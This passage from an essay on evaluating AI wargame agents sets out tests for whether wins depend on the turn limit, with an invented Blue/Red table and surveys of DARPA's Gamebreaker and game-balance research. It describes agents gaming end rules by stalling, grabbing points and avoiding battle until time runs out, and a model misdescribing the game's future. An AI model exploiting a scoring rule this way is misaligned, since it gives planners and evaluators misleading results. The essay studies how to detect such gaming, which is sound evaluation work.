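| Bar the entrant | None; the weakness remains | Hide the method, or leave it to someone else | Lenat's account |

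## How to tell whether a win depends on the clock

An agent that wins 80% of its games may be good at fighting or only at being ahead when play stops. An evaluator can find out which by changing how the game ends, keeping the map, forces and agents the same, and seeing which results change. Payne's tournament could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, because the models were given different stories in the deadline games and the open-ended games.

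### The tests

Counting the games that reach the limit is a sensible first step. *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) reports 54 matches between language models in a small wargame with a limit of 80 turns. A timeout earned 1 point and a loss 0, so a losing model had a reason to stall, but every match was over by turn 23. The matches therefore provide no evidence about stalling, and a longer limit would probably not have produced any. A limit of 15 turns might have produced some, since the average nuclear victory took 18.9 turns.

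If games do reach the limit, the evaluator can run five tests:

1. Replay the same agents with the limit halved, doubled and drawn at random. If the game has no limit, as in Lenat's *Traveller* final, impose one and score the position.
2. Run the games with the turn number hidden from the agents, and again with it visible.
3. Record the score at the usual limit, then let play continue, first for one turn that neither side expected and then for many.
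4. Count victories before the limit, victories on points at the limit, ties and defeats separately.
5. Train a new opponent against the agent and reward it only for decisive victories, so that it learns to punish passivity.

Changing the clock should affect each exploit differently. If an agent relies on a last-turn attack, its win rate drops sharply when the game runs one turn longer, because the opponent can now reply. Hiding the turn number also lowers its win rate, unless the agent can count turns from memory. A protected lead survives one extra turn but may disappear over 20. An agent that stalls for ties will lose more of those games as the limit grows.

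A longer limit also changes the agent's input, which can confuse the results. The agent that Palma and colleagues trained receives the fraction of the game that has passed, so on turn 15 it receives one half in a 30-turn game and one quarter in a 60-turn game. An agent that was trained on 30-turn games and receives the turn number has never encountered turn 31, and may play badly from then on just because the input is unfamiliar. With a language model, the evaluator can vary the limit stated in the prompt separately from the real one, which shows whether the model is reacting to the deadline or just running out of time.

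A test should change only one clock at a time. *JevSpawn* (2026) raised the number of rounds its agents could use on puzzles from 36 to 108. Without a time limit, the average score on the puzzle 2048 rose from 315 to 1,102. With a deadline of 300 seconds, 85% of the 108-round attempts timed out and scored zero, and the average was 125. Someone who saw only the runs with a deadline could have concluded that more rounds made the agents worse.

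*Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) tested whether a 40-turn limit explained why some agents failed at a packing puzzle. It raised the limit to 80 and 160 turns, but also raised the clock time from 3,000 to 4,000 seconds. The agents still failed, and most of their longer episodes ran out of clock time. The paper concludes only that the original turn limit did not cause the failure, and does not claim that the agents would fail with unlimited time.

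The tests are also of little use for an agent that plays badly however long the game is. *CEO-Bench* (2026) has language models run a simulated business. When the researchers cut the simulation to 50 days, a tenth of its usual length, and asked the models to finish with as much cash as possible, no model ended with more than it started with.

*Legal Is Not Good* (Lucca, 2026) is a good model for reporting results. It tests small language models and other programs on a new hex game, which a player wins by capturing the enemy capital or by having the higher score after round 30. Lucca wrote down the expected results before the test games, had the agents swap sides on each map, and gave a 95% confidence interval for every win rate. With 50 games, the interval can extend about 13 percentage points either way.

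Lucca also counts draws separately, and a draw requires equal scores after round 30. One small model won 2 games, lost 30 and drew 18 against a player that moved at random, so at least 36% of those games lasted to the limit. Lucca's main results combine captures with wins on score, which a test for clock exploits would have to separate. "Timeout" in Lucca means a reply that took more than 60 seconds, so its timeouts are not comparable with MiniHedgemony's timeout rate.

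Testing three turn limits shows the win rate only at those limits. *Where Does Balance Break?* (Mukai, Kato and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that searches for the settings at which a win rate leaves an acceptable range, such as 40–60%. It screens many settings with little computation and runs most of its simulations on those near the edge of the range, where a few lucky games could change whether a setting appears acceptable. The paper's examples of settings are attack power and speed, but the same search could find the turn limit at which an agent's advantage disappears.

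### An invented example

Suppose Blue is an agent trained on 30-turn games against a fixed Red opponent. Destroying the enemy wins at once, and otherwise the side with more points at the limit wins. Blue wins 80% of its games at 30 turns but only 35% at 60. The evaluator plays 200 games for each test:

| Test | Blue destroys Red | Blue wins on points | Tie | Red wins | Blue's total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
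| 30 turns, as in training | 8% | 72% | 4% | 16% | 80% |
| 60 turns | 12% | 23% | 5% | 60% | 35% |
| 15 turns | 3% | 57% | 12% | 28% | 60% |
| Random limit of 25–35 turns | 8% | 68% | 5% | 19% | 76% |
| 30 turns, turn number hidden | 8% | 70% | 4% | 18% | 78% |
| 30 turns plus one unexpected turn | 8% | 69% | 5% | 18% | 77% |
| 30 turns, Red trained to punish passivity | 5% | 36% | 6% | 53% | 41% |
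| 60 turns, Blue retrained for 60 | 44% | 22% | 5% | 29% | 66% |

With 200 games each, the 95% intervals are about 74–85% and 29–42%, so the difference between 80% and 35% is too large to be chance. The agent's success depends on the length of the game, but we can't tell why from these two numbers alone. Blue may be protecting a lead that Red would eventually overturn. Blue may also play badly after turn 30 because it has never played that far, or Red may receive reinforcements on turn 40, which would make the longer game a different military problem.

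Nine in ten of Blue's wins at 30 turns are on points, and without retraining it rarely destroys Red, whatever the game length. Blue is unlikely to be relying on a last-turn attack, because it does almost as well when the turn limit is random, when it cannot see the turn number, and when play continues for one more turn. It is probably getting ahead early and then avoiding battle. The result against the more aggressive Red suggests that this worked partly because the original Red was not aggressive enough to prevent it.

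Retraining shows that Blue can win most 60-turn games, usually by destroying Red. If the retrained agent had also won only 35% of them, the evaluator would have had more reason to think that time favours Red and that an early lead is the best Blue can get.

It is still unclear whether the original agent lost at 60 turns because its lead was fragile or because the later turns were unfamiliar. To find out, the evaluator could have a different player take over Blue's position at turn 30. Goodman and colleagues point out that programs that plan by simulating possible moves can play sensibly without training if the game runs fast and can be copied from any position. If such a program also loses Blue's lead, the lead was worth less than the score suggested.

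None of these results shows that Blue's strategy is wrong, because that depends on what happens after turn 30 in the war the game represents.

### When playing for time is sound

An agent that could not use real deadlines would be a poor commander. Armies often play for time. A garrison can succeed without winning a battle if it holds out until relief arrives, and so can a rearguard if it delays the enemy long enough for the main force to escape. Armies also face fixed limits. Aircraft run out of fuel, and on 11 November 1918 commanders on the Western Front knew hours in advance that the fighting would stop at 11 a.m.

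Many simulated deadlines have no such meaning. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) describes simulations in which eight agents, all running on the same language model, each led a country for 14 turns, with one turn representing a day. The researchers chose 14 turns because they learned too little about the models from shorter runs, and longer runs cost too much. Those are sensible reasons to stop an experiment, but they give a country no reason to act before day 14.

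The agent is arguably not at fault in either case, since it did what the rules rewarded, and Lenat himself regarded Eurisko's discoveries as loopholes in the rules. Someone who wants to use the strategy outside the game still needs to know whether it would work there.

The test is whether what makes the strategy succeed also exists in the conflict being represented. To apply it, the designer names the event that the last turn stands for, adds it to the simulation and lets play continue. For the Red garrison in the town, the designer would add the relief column and see whether it drives Blue away. If the designer cannot name an event, and the town falls on turn 8, Red won because of the end rule.

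A real deadline may justify some uses of the clock but not others. A ceasefire stops the enemy from firing back, but it does not replace the troops lost in a final assault or rebuild a city. Even if the ceasefire is real, an agent that destroys the city on the last turn is exploiting the end rule if the score doesn't count the damage. When the deadline is uncertain, such as when relief could arrive at any time between turn 5 and turn 10, the designer should draw the arrival turn at random. The random limit is then part of the scenario rather than a device to confuse the agent.

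A weakness of this criterion is that the extended game must also end somewhere. The designer can keep adding turns until they no longer change which strategy does best. If the best strategy keeps changing, the designer should report how the answer varies with the length of the war. Designers may also disagree about how the war would continue, and simulating more turns will not settle that.

### Searching for flaws on purpose

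AI agents that exploit loopholes can help people find them before anyone else does. The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, funded such a search. Its call for proposals, *Gamebreaker*, offered each team up to $1 million over two nine-month phases. Teams would use AI to measure a game's balance, work out which settings affected it most, and find the new weapons, tactics or rule changes that would upset it most. DARPA also planned to supply some changes itself and have the teams predict their effects.

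DARPA's *Gamebreaker AI Effort Gets Under Way* (2020) announced nine teams with two games each. StarCraft II was the most popular choice, and Northrop Grumman's team picked the commercial wargame *Command: Modern Operations*. When Northrop Grumman announced its contract that August, one of its directors said the approach could help create intelligent systems that might improve military strategy, and that the company was exploring future uses for it, according to Defense Daily. DARPA had promised an update after the first phase, but its programme page now lists Gamebreaker as complete and reports no results.

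In *Game Balancing using Koopman-based Learning* (2021), Avila, Fonoberova and colleagues studied a small StarCraft II battle between two kinds of unit, Marines and Roaches. They raised or lowered each unit's health and attack strength by up to 50% and ran 10 games for each of 601 combinations, always with the same trained agents. From these 6,010 games they built a mathematical model of how the battle develops, and used it to find settings at which both sides lose health at about the same rate.

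| | Original settings | Rebalanced settings |
|---|---|---|
| Games won by the Marines | 100% | 20% |
| Average length in steps | 14.5 | 65 |
| Marines' health left at the end | 55% | 2% |
| Roaches' health left at the end | 3% | 16% |

The Marines still won only 2 of the 10 rebalanced games. Avila and colleagues explain that the game has no randomness, so a tiny advantage at the start decides the winner every time, even if both sides are nearly destroyed. They did not test a turn limit, but a limit of 30 steps would have made no difference to the original battles and would have cut off nearly all the rebalanced ones. Because rebalancing can make a limit matter by accident, designers should repeat the clock tests after changing anything else that affects how long a game lasts.

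Working on MicroRTS at Purdue University, DeLaurentis, Panchal and colleagues (2021) present a system in *Toward automated game balance* that identifies the settings that cause an imbalance and adjusts them until the game is balanced again. A Purdue thesis, *Feasibility of Game Theory and Mechanism Design Techniques to Understand Game Balance*, notes that designers could use its method to create imbalances as well as detect them.

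The programme's military purpose was to create imbalance. Game companies want fair games, but DARPA describes military strategists as looking for technologies that give one side the greatest possible advantage. For that purpose, it matters a great deal whether an advantage comes from a weapon or from the rule that ends the game. DARPA's definition of balance doesn't distinguish between the two, since it only requires that players of equal skill each win about half the time. A game between two identical agents that both wait 29 turns and attack on the thirtieth could meet that definition. In its call for proposals, DARPA asked for measures beyond wins and losses but did not mention time limits.

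*Assessing Video Game Balance using Autonomous Agents* (2023) proposes replacing some manual play-testing with trained agents. Long, Perez-Liebana and Samothrakis use simulated players with different styles to estimate what point value each unit in a miniature wargame should have. In *Towards Balanced Wargames* (2026), Raj, McKendrick and colleagues study a game in which missiles and aircraft attack a defended shoreline. Their program improves attackers and defenders in turn, testing every strategy against the whole opposing population so that neither side can succeed by exploiting a single weak opponent. Designers can adjust the game's win conditions, including time limits.

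A search specifically for ways to exploit the clock would need a different reward. For example, an evaluator could train an agent to maximise the difference between its score at the limit and its score 10 turns later, with a competent player controlling both sides for those extra turns. The tactics the agent learned would show the weaknesses of the end rule.

### Using advice from trained agents

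Black and Darken (2024), in *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming*, want to build an agent that could advise military planners and commanders. They train their agents in Atlatl, a deliberately simple simulation that scores kills, losses and the holding of urban areas. Cannon and Goericke used the same simulation, and some of their agents occupied a city and left the enemy untouched until time ran out. A planner who received this as advice would read that the best course is to seize the city and avoid battle. The planner would not see that the city earned points every turn, or that nobody had checked what the untouched enemy would do after the game ended.

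The danger is greatest where analysts compare options by their win rates. Goodman and colleagues explain that in wargames for procurement, analysts repeat a tightly controlled scenario many times to measure the differences between a few pieces of equipment. Suppose a fast, light vehicle wins more often in a 20-turn game, but a slow, well-armoured one wins more often in a 40-turn game. The turn limit would then determine which vehicle is bought. The analysts should either report both results or explain which length matches the war they are planning for.

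Checking is harder when the AI works quickly. The U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management* reports that in a September 2025 experiment, AI produced courses of action in tens of seconds, compared with minutes or tens of minutes by hand. Few battle managers could run hundreds of replays in that time. The developers would have to run them in advance, on scenarios close to those the system will face, and tell users how far ahead the system simulates.

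Analysts can also ask the model to explain its moves. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT play Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers in a five-turn Arctic crisis. Wolfe (2026), in *Playing the Adversary*, reports that experts found its behaviour coherent but too cautious and rational for Russia, partly because the prompt penalised escalation. They also complained that it described what its moves achieved without explaining why it had chosen them. Wolfe recommends an audit every turn in which the model lists the alternatives, why it rejected them and how its choice serves its objective. If a game has a turn limit, analysts could also ask the model what its opponent would do if the game ran one more turn.

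A written answer is weaker evidence than a replay, though. On the final turn of one game, GPT-5.2 described retaliation as a risk when none was possible, so a model's account of the future may have little to do with the rules of the game. Goodman and colleagues describe a type of wargame called plan variation testing, in which people examine part of a single plan in detail and often replay it several times. An agent's proposal would suit this format, and officers could take over both sides at the turn limit and keep playing.
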